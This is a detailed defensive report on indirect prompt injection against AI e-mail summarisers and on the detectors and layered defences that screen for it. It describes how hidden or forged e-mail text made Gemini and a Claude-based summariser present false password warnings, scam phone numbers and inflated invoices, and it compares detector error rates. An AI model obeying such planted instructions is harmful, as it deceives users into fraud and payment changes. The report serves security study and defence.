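An attacker who plants text in a web page has to wait for an assistant to visit it, but anyone who knows an e-mail address can send text straight to that person's inbox. On 10 July 2025, 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme for AI, published a demonstration of this kind of attack on Gemini in Gmail. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes an e-mail containing text hidden from the recipient. When the recipient clicked the button for a summary, Gemini added a warning that their Gmail password had been compromised and gave a phone number to call, which in a real attack would connect them to the scammer.

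The hidden passage was written as though it had an administrator's authority, and Figueroa thinks this made Gemini give it priority. Ye and colleagues later found that models treat text according to how it sounds, which fits this explanation. The e-mail needed no link or attachment, so a spam filter had little to detect. Figueroa gives no success rate.

The security firm HiddenLayer had already reported in 2024 that Gemini was vulnerable to indirect injection in Gmail and other Google Workspace applications, according to SC Media's *Gemini for Workspace susceptible to indirect prompt injection, researchers say*.

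Figueroa rated the social impact as moderate, because an attacker could send the e-mail in bulk but still needed the user to do something. Startup Daily's *Scammers can now use Google Gemini for phishing as pretend AI* describes how a reporter for Information Age repeated the attack and found that it also worked in the summaries Gmail produces automatically for longer threads. This reduces the user's part to opening the thread and believing the summary at the top.

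### Why people trust the summary more than the e-mail

Most people have learned to be suspicious of an e-mail that says their password is compromised, and they check the sender's address, the spelling and the link. A summary removes most of these clues, because the model rewrites everything in the same competent style and the result appears in Google's own interface. A user might also expect Google to show warnings about Gmail passwords.

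Apollo Raines, a software developer quoted in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* (Arntz, 2026), also says that people distrust e-mail but have not yet learned to distrust their assistant. Checking the original e-mail doesn't necessarily help either. Someone who opened the one in the 0DIN demonstration would have found an ordinary message with no warning, and might well have concluded that Gemini had noticed something they had missed.

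The attacker also no longer has to impersonate Google as the sender. Any harmless-looking sender will do, because the impersonation happens in the summary. The scam links in Grok's replies similarly relied on users' trust in the assistant.

### Google's reply and the search for real cases

Google said it had seen no evidence of anyone using the method in a real attack. A spokesperson told Information Age that the company had deployed numerous defences, including some against misleading responses. Tom's Guide reports that some were still being added to the product. Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025) includes the measures Google listed to the press. Google had announced most of them in June, a month before the disclosure. It does not appear to have said when the demonstrated e-mail stopped working.

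The claim that there was no known abuse was credible at the time. Google can examine an enormous amount of mail, and an earlier search by the security firm Kaspersky, published on its site Securelist, had found no spam e-mails that used injection maliciously. The closest example was a newsletter with a joke instruction to tell people how amazing the newsletter was. But both companies could find only text they recognised as injection, and a victim who called a number from a summary would probably report a phone scam, not an injection.

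On 7 October 2026 the e-mail security firm Barracuda described a phishing campaign that tried to manipulate both recipients and their AI assistants. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, explains that the recipient saw what looked like internal correspondence, with a password-protected attachment and its password, while the e-mail also contained hidden instructions for an AI assistant. If the recipient ignored the message, the assistant might still present it as legitimate or urgent and direct them back to it.

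Barracuda described what the instructions could do but did not show that they worked. It named no assistant that had obeyed them and did not say how widespread the campaign was. Arntz adds that hidden text reaches the model only if the e-mail tool passes it on, which varies from tool to tool. The finding is therefore evidence of an attempt, much like the scam page with 24 injections aimed at advertisement review.

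Another of Barracuda's examples seems more dangerous. An invoice e-mail contained hidden instructions for the summarising model to list a change to a supplier's payment details as a priority action. An employee working through a list of actions may never look at the e-mail itself, whereas one who is told only that a suspicious e-mail is urgent still has to look at it and may recognise the fraud.

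A second security firm, Sublime Security, saw something similar on 22 October. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes messages that posed as invoices for about $88,000 from a cybersecurity company and went mostly to financial controllers. They included invented earlier correspondence and also carried hidden text for an e-mail agent. This is again evidence of what fraudsters think is worth trying, not evidence that an agent fell for it.

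### Training Gemini to ignore injections

Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes a series of defences for Gemini in Workspace. The reasoning is that an attack has to get past all of them, so no single defence has to be perfect.

The innermost defence is the model's own training, which Google calls model hardening. The injected text still reaches Gemini, but Gemini should be less likely to follow it. According to Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), an automated system repeatedly attacked Gemini with injections that tried to obtain sensitive information. Google then trained Gemini on these scenarios to do what the user had originally asked.

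Model training is the only layer for which Google has published attack success rates. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports rates of 92% for Gemini 2.0 and 18% for Gemini 2.5 on a set of older attacks. In a comparison that included an added warning to the model, the rates were 94.6% and 6.2%, so the 6.2% figure reflects both the training and the warning.

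That is a large improvement, but older attacks are an easy test by Google DeepMind's own standard. Its researchers warn that testing a defence only against fixed attacks gives a false sense of security, because real attackers change the text until something works. They also say that "no model is completely immune".

A bigger problem with these figures is that they don't measure false summaries. The tests counted an attack as successful only if Gemini made a tool call that sent private data to the attacker. If Gemini had instead falsely told the user that their password was compromised, or misstated an invoice by a factor of five, the attack would have counted as a failure. The training scenarios had the same emphasis. A model that learns to ignore commands to leak data may well get better at ignoring commands to write a false sentence, since both interrupt the user's task, but these tests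 can't confirm it.

Suppose the 6.2% did apply to false warnings. If a scammer sent a million e-mails and Gemini summarised 5% of them, 1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.062 = 3,100 people would see the warning, which could still be enough to make stealing passwords by phone worthwhile.

### Classifiers on incoming content

Google also runs classifiers that look for malicious instructions in e-mails and files before Gemini uses them. If a classifier finds such instructions in everything the user asked about, Gemini gives no answer. If it finds them in only some of the material, Gemini answers from the rest.

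This layer could stop the false password warning, because the warning depends on an instruction in the e-mail. It is of little use against a plain lie, which contains no instruction to detect. Google gives neither a detection rate nor a false positive rate for these classifiers. It reports in its post that Gmail blocks more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, but that figure is for the ordinary mail filter and doesn't measure protection against injections.

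Filtering also changes what the user reads. According to Google's help page, a user who asks for a summary of several messages may get no summary at all if one of them is malicious. An attacker could presumably block someone's summaries by sending them an e-mail with an obvious injection. If Gemini leaves out only the malicious message, the summary is incomplete, but the user gets a warning that the content has security risks, which is much better than getting a false summary with no warning.

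### Reminders and marked text

A third layer, "security thought reinforcement", places instructions around the content to remind Gemini to do the user's task and ignore any adversarial commands. Like training, this layer affects whether Gemini obeys such commands. Google's diagram of the layer also includes a reasoning step that can block the answer.

Reminders are easy to add, and developers can change them without retraining the model. They are about as old as the attack itself, and Goodside's reminder did not stop GPT-3 from following injected instructions. Today's models have more training in how to use a warning, which is perhaps why the lowest attack success rate Google published came from a trained model that also had one.

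A related method, called spotlighting, marks outside text so that the model can tell where it came from. Google DeepMind tested this and several other methods, including asking the model to reflect on its own answer. The methods considerably reduced the success rate of fixed attacks, but spotlighting and self-reflection were much less effective against attacks that adapted to the defence. One possible reason, suggested by the role-label experiments, is that a passage's style can outweigh its label.

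Marking can help the model treat a sentence in an e-mail as part of the message and not as an order, but it doesn't show whether the sentence is true. A correctly marked e-mail may still give an invoice amount of €46,200 when the real amount is much lower. Google has not published any figure for how well its reminders work in Workspace.

### Cleaning links and formatting

The next layer works on Gemini's answer. Assistants often write in Markdown, a notation for formatting text, which can include images stored elsewhere on the web. If an injection gets an assistant to put private data into an image's address, displaying the image sends that data to whoever runs the server hosting it. Gemini does not display such external images. This closes the route however the injected text is worded, as parameterised queries do for SQL injection.

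Google also checks the links in a summary against Safe Browsing, its service for identifying dangerous sites, and replaces suspicious ones with the words "suspicious link removed". This check does depend on recognising dangerous sites, so it may miss a new phishing site.

The Information Age test is a small trial of this layer. In July 2025 the reporter got Gemini to display a link to an active phishing site, although Google had described the link check in June. Either the check had not reached the reporter's account or it did not recognise the site, but the published report doesn't show which.

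Link cleaning would not have affected the original demonstration, because the warning contained a phone number. Figueroa suggests scanning Gemini's output for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language. Flagging every summary that contains one of these would cause frequent false alarms, since a summary of a dentist's reminder should include the dentist's number. It would be more useful to check whether a number in the summary also appears in the part of the e-mail that the recipient can see, because a number that appears only in the hidden part should not be in the summary.

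### Confirmation before actions

For some risky operations, Gemini has to ask the user first. In Google's example, Gemini is asked to delete all of Saturday's events, so it lists the three it found and waits for approval. Of the four steps, this blocks the one where the model's output is used on the user, even if the model has already followed an injection.

Outside researchers Nassi, Cohen and Yair showed why this is needed by sending e-mails and calendar invitations that compromised Gemini when the user asked about their messages or events. The effects included switching on appliances in the user's home and recording the user on video. After Google deployed measures against these attacks, the researchers judged that the risk could fall to between very low and medium. Their rating provides an outside opinion, but it is not a measured success rate and it covers the measures only as a whole.

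Asking the user for confirmation does not stop the false password warning, because the user requested the summary and there is no unusual operation to approve. The harmful action is the phone call, which the user makes on another device. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does not prevent this attack either.

False text can even undermine confirmation. Suppose a summary falsely says that a supplier has changed its bank account. The employee asks the assistant to update the supplier's record, the assistant shows the new account number and asks whether to proceed, and the employee says yes. Confirmation protects users from actions they don't want, but the attacker's false summary has made the employee want this change.

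### Notices to users

When one of the defences stops something, Gemini can show a notice with a link to a help article. In Google's example, Gemini replaces its summary of a file with a yellow banner. The user can then see why the summary is missing and may be more careful with the sender's next e-mail.

A notice appears only if another layer has detected the attack. If every layer misses the false warning, no banner appears, and some users may take that as a sign that the summary is safe. Google is also teaching users that Gemini displays real security warnings, which the fake one in the 0DIN attack resembles. The real notices appear in a banner outside the summary's text, but this helps only users who know it.

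Google gives no figures on how often users see these notices or whether they behave differently afterwards.

### Collecting new attacks

*Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes how Google keeps the other layers up to date. Google gathers attacks from its own testers, automated attack systems, researchers in its bounty programme and public reports. Staff reproduce each attack and add it to a catalogue. Google then generates variants of the attack, trains its classifiers on some and keeps the others for testing.

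Google can make some fixes much faster, without waiting for a new model. It can change the rules about links, confirmation and the order in which Gemini may use its tools, because these are settings in a central policy engine. It can also block a particular pattern of text, which stops the exact attack that someone reported but probably not a reworded one.

Collecting attacks shortens the time for which a known attack keeps working, but it doesn't break any step of the chain by itself. It can't cover attacks that nobody has noticed, and a false sentence is harder to notice than a deleted calendar. Google's bounty rules also give outside researchers less reason to work on misleading summaries than on injections that change a victim's account.

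Another drawback of a shared catalogue is that layers that learn from the same examples are more likely to miss the same attacks. Google uses its catalogue for the classifiers, for the wording of its reminders and for training Gemini. If three layers each miss 10% of attacks, one attack in a thousand gets through when their mistakes are unrelated (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but one in ten when they all miss the same 10%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between.

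Google must have a good idea of the answer. Gavish describes how Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without each defence to measure the difference. The post doesn't include those measurements. Its only figure is a 75% increase in the generation of synthetic data, which measures effort. Gavish says that training has lowered the success rate of attacks, but not by how much.

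### When only the text changes

Google's training, classifiers and reminders are the layers that matter most against an attack that changes only a summary. All three depend on a model distinguishing an instruction from the rest of the e-mail, so none gives the kind of guarantee that comes from refusing to load external images. Link cleaning also helps if the false text contains a link to a site Google already distrusts. Google has not published how often false-summary attacks succeed, with or without its defences.

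In August 2026 the security firm Forcepoint tested its own summariser, an Outlook add-in that sent each e-mail to Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, Gibney compared two e-mails that looked almost identical to the recipient. One contained hidden text with a different invoice amount and date, and an instruction to use them. The hidden text made up nearly half of what the model received.

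Forcepoint defined success in advance and had each e-mail summarised ten times. All ten summaries of the altered e-mail gave the false date and the false amount, which was more than five times the real one. They also left out the real deadline and a person's name that every summary of the clean e-mail had included. None mentioned a contradiction, so the reader had no reason to open the original.

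The attack succeeded in all ten runs, but they used one message and one model with randomness set to zero, so they are closer to one result repeated than to ten separate attempts. Forcepoint had also deliberately left out the usual protections. The system prompt was two sentences long, and nothing marked the e-mail as untrusted. The result can't be applied to Gemini, but it does show that an attack on an unprotected summariser can succeed completely without a tool call. In the tests described in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, all ten runs would have counted as failed attacks.

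The simplest remedy for this e-mail, and for the one in the 0DIN demonstration, is to give the model only the text that the recipient can see. Figueroa and Gibney both recommend this. It acts on intake, the first step of the chain, and doesn't require anyone to work out what the hidden text means. Raines agrees that every vendor should do it but calls it an arms race, because attackers keep finding new ways to hide text. Google's June 2025 post does not list removing hidden text among its layers of defence, though Google may do it without saying so.

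In September, the same Forcepoint team tested six e-mails that used forged earlier messages in the thread to bypass that remedy. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* that the forged content could alter the summary even without hidden text or anything that looked like a command. Like the planted recommendations in deep-research reports, the forged content is false information rather than command injection, so a model that ignored every injected instruction could still repeat it.

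A summariser could reduce the harm by saying who made each claim. "The sender writes that the supplier has a new bank account" is accurate even if the sender is lying, while "Update the supplier's bank account" presents the lie as the assistant's own advice. Figueroa similarly proposes visually separating Gemini's own words from material in the e-mail. For payments, Barracuda recommends that a person approve every change to a supplier's details. That person would have to call the supplier on a number the company already had, because the number in the e-mail may be false and the summary may repeat it.

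## Classifiers that screen inputs: Prompt Shields, moderation and jailbreak detection

Google has not published error rates for the classifiers that check e-mails before Gemini uses them, but researchers have tested many comparable detectors since 2025. The same detector can catch 95% of attacks in one test and 2% in another, partly because the test material differs and partly because there is disagreement about what a detector should find.

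### Three questions about the same text

Moderation classifiers look for prohibited content, such as threats or hate speech. Jailbreak detectors check whether the user is trying to get around the model's rules. Injection detectors check whether material that the model should only read contains instructions aimed at the model.

Suppose a seller adds a polite sentence to a product page, asking any AI assistant to recommend this product over its competitors. A moderation filter finds nothing offensive in it, and a jailbreak detector finds no attempt to break a safety rule, since recommending products is a normal job for an assistant. The sentence is a problem only because the seller has no authority over a shopper's assistant. The same request would be legitimate if the seller typed it to a model that writes the company's advertisements, so an injection detector can't judge it reliably without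 knowing where it came from.

Vendors separate the checks in a similar way. Microsoft's *Content Safety Service* detects material that is "potentially offensive, risky, or otherwise undesirable" and offers injection analysis as a separate operation. The page for *Prompt Guard 86M*, a detector Meta released in 2024, gives a request much like the seller's as its example of an injection and a demand to ignore earlier instructions as its example of a jailbreak.

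Moderation models catch some injections. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested Llama Guard 3-1B, a small moderation model from Meta, on 3,918 prompts, about half of them attacks. It caught 42% of the attacks. It would probably catch a smaller share of injections worded as polite requests, because many attacks in the test explicitly told the model to disregard its instructions or used role-play, as jailbreaks often do.

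Moderation can also protect other users by checking the output. It could have blocked the job bot's threat against the president even if no one had recognised the tweet that caused it as an injection. But it would not catch a false invoice amount or a biased hotel recommendation, because these look like ordinary answers.

### How Prompt Shields checks a request

Prompt Shields is a detector for applications that businesses build on Microsoft's Foundry platform. It looks for two types of attack. In a user prompt attack, the user tries to get around the system's rules. A document attack is an indirect injection, for example through an e-mail or a web page. Microsoft used to call the detection of user prompt attacks "Jailbreak risk detection".

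Prompt Shields can look for both types of attack in the user's input, and for document attacks in a tool's response, such as a page that an agent has just fetched. The developer chooses which of these to scan and whether to block flagged text or only annotate it. If a result has "detected" set to true and "filtered" set to false, Prompt Shields found an attack but let the text through.

An application can also send flagged text to a person for review, as Microsoft suggests in its setup advice. Microsoft shows detections as alerts in Defender, its security software, so both the application's developers and the company's security staff can see them.

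The document shield has a category called "Manipulated Content" for commands to falsify, hide or push specific information. This category would include the seller's request and the false password warning in Gmail. Microsoft's severity rules give no rating to an injection that only manipulates the output, but its document shield classifies the same thing as an attack worth blocking.

Checking user prompts and documents separately works less well when someone else has written the user's prompt. The text behind a "Summarize with AI" button arrives as the user's message, so an application would probably check it as a user prompt. A request in that text to remember a website as a trusted source doesn't break any of the system's rules, so the user-prompt shield would be unlikely to flag it.

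Microsoft suggests that developers who get too many false alarms annotate flagged content instead of blocking it, review which categories cause the alarms, and perhaps exempt trusted sources from document scanning. Exempting trusted sources is risky if "trusted" means internal. In the Slack AI demonstrations, the malicious message was in the company's own workspace.

### Prompt Guard 2

Meta replaced its first detector in 2025 with Prompt Guard 2, which developers can download and run themselves. It labels a text "malicious" only if the text explicitly tries to override the model's earlier instructions. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* says the company dropped the separate "injection" label because its aim was "too broad to be useful". Meta's developer guide, *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, still describes the product as detecting both injections and jailbreaks. The definition still covers injections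 that openly try to override instructions, but it no longer covers the seller's polite request.

Meta had a good reason to narrow the definition, because the first version often flagged harmless text. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, ran both versions on harmless text that tools had returned to simulated AI agents. The first version flagged 31.9% of these texts, and the larger model in the second version flagged 0.6%. Meta also changed the training method, so the narrower definition may explain only part of the improvement.

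In Meta's test, the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5% of attacks while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless texts (the false positive rate). The first version of Prompt Guard had caught 21.2%. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 model caught 88.7% and took 19 milliseconds instead of 92. But the test used direct jailbreaks from a private collection, so these figures don't measure how well Prompt Guard 2 finds instructions in a web page or an e-mail. On the attacks that Shire and Kim collected, the larger model caught 36.9%.

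Prompt Guard 2 reads at most 512 tokens (a few hundred words) at a time, so developers have to split longer texts into segments. This increases false alarms, because each segment can trigger one. If the false-alarm rate were 1% per segment and the errors were independent, a harmless document of 20 segments would have an 18% chance of at least one alarm (1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18).

Meta also offers Prompt Guard 2 as part of LlamaFirewall, a toolkit that combines several checks. *Cybersecurity for Agents* reports that LlamaFirewall reduced the attack success rate from 17.6% to 1.7% in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for AI agents. AlignmentCheck, another check in the toolkit, caught 83% of attacks in a private test, with a false positive rate of 2.5%.

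### Detectors that use a language model or read its activity

A developer can also ask a general language model whether a text contains an injection. The model can take the user's request into account, which should help it notice instructions to do something the user did not ask for. But it needs much more computing power than a small classifier, and an injection might work on it too, because it reads the attacker's text.

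In *WAInjectBench* (2025), a judge built on GPT-4o caught 38% of attacks on average, with rates from 0% to 94% depending on the kind of web content. A judge built the same way on LLaVA-1.5, a small, older model, caught none.

Other detectors measure the model's internal activity when it reads a text. TaskTracker, for example, compares this activity before and after the model reads outside material, and a small classifier uses the difference to predict whether the model has changed tasks.

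Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five methods of this kind on two models, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4. They used 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts for each model, and separated the attacks that the model followed from those it ignored. They measured detection by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

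PIShield was better at detecting failed attacks than successful ones. On Qwen, it scored 0.898 on attacks that the model ignored and 0.637 on those it followed. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention has moved away from the user's instruction, was better at detecting successful attacks, scoring 0.691 on those the model ignored and 0.949 on those it followed. Both patterns also appeared on Gemma, probably because PIShield learned to recognise the presence of an injection, while Attention Tracker measures something closer to its effect.

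PIShield had the best overall score on Gemma by a wide margin, but Attention Tracker did better on both models when only successful attacks were counted, and those are the only attacks that matter to a person reading the model's answer. An AUROC also doesn't show how many false alarms a detector would raise at a usable setting.

A model can recognise an attack and still follow it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment by Dong and colleagues on a smaller Qwen model, in which an internal detector flagged 634 steps that contained an injection. In 47% of those steps, the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

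These methods need access to the model's internals while it runs. A company that runs a downloadable model has this access, but one that uses a closed model over the internet usually doesn't. *DriftNet* (2026) cites a warning that a near-perfect score can come from irrelevant features of the test data. Gupta and Tembey mention length and position in the text as examples.

### The same detectors on three benchmarks

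Liu's study is the most useful comparison for operators because it measures both missed attacks and false alarms on the kind of text agents read. Liu replayed the correct tool calls for each task in two simulations, AgentDojo and τ-bench, without running a language model, which produced texts that were certain to be harmless. Liu then added published attacks to some of them. In τ-bench, which simulates customer service, Liu put the attacks in product names, which a marketplace seller could write. The third benchmark, BIPIA, contains e-mails, tables and answers to programming questions, with instructions inserted.

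The study covers fifteen detectors and two general language models acting as judges, and the table shows six of these seventeen. The second column gives the share of harmless AgentDojo tasks in which the detector, at its normal setting, flagged at least one text. For the last three columns, Liu set each detector to a false positive rate of 1% on the relevant benchmark.

| Detector | Harmless tasks blocked | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
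|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (larger model) | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | not reported | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | not reported | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |

PIGuard has the best score on BIPIA and one of the worst on AgentDojo. Its training data included 1,116 examples from BIPIA. Liu left out the attacks in this data, but the rest came from the same generator and appeared in the same kinds of documents. An earlier comparison had concluded from BIPIA that PIGuard detects indirect injection effectively.

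The form of the text seems to matter more than the wording of the attack. PIGuard's training data also included 53 of the 62 attacks that Liu used in τ-bench, but as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the product records that contained these attacks and 55.8% of those with attacks absent from its training data. It also classified a message confirming a password change as an attack, with complete confidence. Liu found no attacks from the three benchmarks in Horizon-Labs's training data, but its developers had trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses.

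Liu also compared the detectors' rankings across benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For rankings by detection rate, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks. For rankings by false positive rate, τ was 0.67 between the agent benchmarks. An operator can therefore learn something from published false positive rates for similar applications, but published detection rates may be a poor basis for choosing a detector.

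The results for attacks that change the assistant's answers are worse than the table suggests. All the attacks in AgentDojo try to make the agent take an action. BIPIA also has attacks that change how the assistant answers the user's question, and the Qwen judge caught only 1% of these, possibly because Liu had prompted it to look for unwanted actions. Sheltron, a small classifier, caught 87% of the same attacks, but only 16% of one group of attacks on code. The hardest to detect were BIPIA's attacks that try to get the assistant to do an unrelated harmless task. No detector except PIGuard caught more than 39% of them.

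Detectors do worse against attackers who adapt to them, so Liu's rates, which come from fixed attacks, are best read as upper limits.

### Harmless text about injection

A security newsletter may contain the same words as an attack. The usual tests rarely show how a detector handles such text, because most of their harmless examples have nothing to do with security.

Shire and Kim collected 872 harmless prompts on subjects such as security and system prompts from public collections, and wrote another 600 themselves. They also trained three detectors. The best had an F1 score, which combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, of 0.988 out of 1 on ordinary test data. It wrongly flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, but 31% of the public security-related prompts and 48% of the ones they wrote to be difficult.

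Changing the threshold did not let any of the three detectors keep an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging at most 10% of the public security-related prompts. In one training run of the best detector, 32% of all the security-related prompts wrongly scored 0.9 or higher.

Training on more harmless examples nearly eliminated false alarms on the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote, but many remained on the public prompts. As with PIGuard, the improvement was mostly limited to text that resembled the training examples.

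Moderation models have the same weakness to a lesser degree. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) tested several on NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in attacks. Two models flagged none of them. The worst, Granite, flagged 1.8% of prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) found a larger effect in detectors and in models trained to resist injection, where a single trigger word in harmless text raised refusals by 40–50%.

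A false alarm can also change what another user reads. If an assistant drops every page that discusses injection, a person who asks about the subject gets an answer based on the remaining pages and may not know that any are missing.

### The LLMail-Inject contest

LLMail-Inject was a public contest in which people attacked an e-mail assistant protected by known defences (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025). Participants wrote to a simulated user whose assistant would summarise messages or answer questions about them, and tried to make the assistant send an e-mail the user had not requested. To win, a participant's e-mail had to reach the model, avoid detection, and make the assistant send exactly the right message to the right address.

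The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. The organisers then strengthened the defences and held a second phase in March and April. In total, 839 people made 461,640 attempts. They knew in general terms how the defences worked, and learned after each attempt which steps had succeeded.

*Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) calculates that 0.814% of attempts succeeded completely in the first phase and 0.337% in the second. The number of attempts includes every failed draft, though, and a persistent attacker needs only one success.

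The table compares the three kinds of detector. A detector's catch rate is the share it flagged of the e-mails that had made the assistant send something. Ranges cover different versions of the same detector. The average number of attempts covers only the first phase and only the teams that eventually succeeded.

| Detector | Caught, first phase | Caught, second phase | Average attempts before success | Harmless e-mails flagged |
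|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields text classifier | 60.4–67.8% | 42.5–48.7% | 89 | 0% |
| TaskTracker | 76.1–94.9% | 89.6–99.8% | 159 | 4.0–5.7% |
| Language model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 506 | 5.0% |

The harmless messages were 1,000 real workplace e-mails from the energy company Enron. The judge caught almost every attack but wrongly flagged about five in every 100 harmless messages. The Prompt Shields classifier wrongly flagged none, but it missed a third or more of the attacks. The organisers didn't use identical thresholds for all the measurements, so the last column doesn't show the exact false-alarm rate for each detection rate beside it.

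Attacks are hard for classifiers to detect partly because normal e-mails often contain instructions, such as a request to forward a report. A successful attack can look like a note from a colleague. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest that detectors should consider whether an instruction addresses the user or the assistant, and whether the user asked for the resulting action.

Combining the detectors raised the catch rate to as much as 99.8%, but also raised the false-alarm rate on the Enron e-mails to 10%. In the second phase, no attempt succeeded against GPT-4o-mini when all the defences were active.

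Avoiding detection also seems to make an attack less effective. In the first phase, the assistant sent an e-mail in about 19% of the attempts that a detector flagged, but in only 4% of those that went undetected. A filter may therefore prevent more harm than its catch rate implies.

The contest counted an attack as successful only if it triggered an unauthorised e-mail, just as Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini counted only leaks. The contest results therefore don't show how often the detectors would have caught a message that merely made a summary false.

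### Eight bad pages in a million

Khodayari and colleagues found instructions to AI on about eight web pages per million. Suppose a detector catches 99% of such pages and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, which would be excellent by the standards of these tests. In a million pages, it would correctly flag about 8 and wrongly flag about 1,000. The share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{0.99 \times 8}{0.99 \times 8 + 0.001 \times 999{,}992} \approx 0.008$$

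or less than 1%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the setting Liu used for comparison, there would be about 10,000 false alarms for the same 8 correct ones. For half the alarms to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless page in 126,000.

The assumption about false alarms is plausible. Liu also gave the detectors 7,504 harmless passages from web pages, business e-mails and software documentation, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model flagged 0.1% of them. The 99% detection rate is much less realistic for text from outside sources. But a lower detection rate would hardly change the number of alarms, because almost all alarms come from harmless pages.

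Small tests can't confirm a false-positive rate as low as 0.1%. Horizon-Labs flagged none of 339 harmless AgentDojo texts, but a detector that wrongly flags 0.9% of harmless texts would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of them. A test would need about 3,000 harmless texts, with none flagged, to give reasonable confidence that the rate is below 0.1%.

The effect of false alarms depends on how the application handles them. If an assistant reads ten pages for each question and drops those the detector flags, about one question in 100 loses a harmless page, and most of those answers will probably still be good. If the detector blocks the whole answer, about one question in 100 goes unanswered to prevent an encounter that would occur in about one question in 12,500. If a person has to review each alarm, only about one in 127 will be real, and the reviewer may well stop looking carefully.

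A much larger share of alarms is correct where attacks are common. If one submission in 100 contained an injection, about 91% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. An operator therefore needs to estimate how common attacks are in its own application, as well as know the detector's error rates.

### What logs add afterwards

A detector set to annotate records suspected attacks but doesn't block them. That record may be the only evidence of an attack, because an altered answer often looks normal to the person who reads it. Help Net Security describes a Microsoft scenario in which a finance analyst asks for a summary of what seems to be a trusted news page. The link contains hidden instructions, but the analyst sees nothing unusual. Someone investigating a misleading summary later could find the instructions only if the system had saved the model's full input.

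David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, possibly including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so failed tool calls could reveal one early. The contest supports this, since even teams facing the weakest detector needed 89 attempts on average. But an attacker who can practise on their own account with the same assistant may leave no failures in the victim's logs.

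An operator that saves inputs can also search them for earlier copies of a newly recognised attack, or run an improved detector over old traffic. Meta likewise promotes Prompt Guard 2 for finding patterns of misuse and the people behind them. An operator can also use its own harmless traffic to measure a detector's false alarms, as Liu recommends, before letting the detector block anything.

None of this helps the first person who reads a false summary, unless someone checks the log and tells them. Full logs also contain users' private messages, so the operator has to protect the logs as carefully as the original messages.

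### A theoretical limit on filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that for some models no efficient filter can recognise every harmful prompt. Their main theorem covers filters that run much faster than the model and have no access to its internals while screening prompts. It also requires the filter to accept nearly all harmless prompts, which rules out a filter that rejects everything.

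The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve. In the best-known version, the solver has to calculate

$$f(n,r) = r^{2^t} \bmod n$$

where *n* is the product of two secret prime numbers. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square *r* and take the remainder *t* times in a row, and adding more computers doesn't help. The person who chose the primes can take a shortcut. An attacker can therefore create a puzzle that the model has time to solve and the filter doesn't, and use its solution to encrypt a harmful request. Ball and colleagues show that such a request can be hidden in a prompt that the filter can't tell from a harmless one.

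The result assumes that time-lock puzzles are slow to solve, which cryptographers widely believe but have not proved. The theorem also requires a model that extracts the puzzle, solves it and carries out the hidden request. Ball and colleagues construct such a model for the proof and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived. The proof shows that such a model can exist, but it does not establish that Gemini or Copilot behaves this way.

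They reply that weaknesses in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them. Their example is a flaw in contracts on the Ethereum blockchain that had seemed theoretical before it was used to steal more than $60 million in 2016. They also extend the result to some filters on outputs, and to more powerful filters if the model cooperates with the attacker. They conclude that filters outside the model can't make it safe.

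The theorem seems to have little to do with the attacks that have changed other people's answers so far. Those attacks used ordinary language, all of which a fast filter could have read. The hard part was deciding whether the text had any authority to give instructions. A small classifier like Prompt Guard 2 fits the theorem's assumption that the filter is weaker than the model, but a judge as large as the model doesn't. Detectors that read the model's internal activity don't fit it either, so the theorem is, if anything, an argument for developing such detectors.

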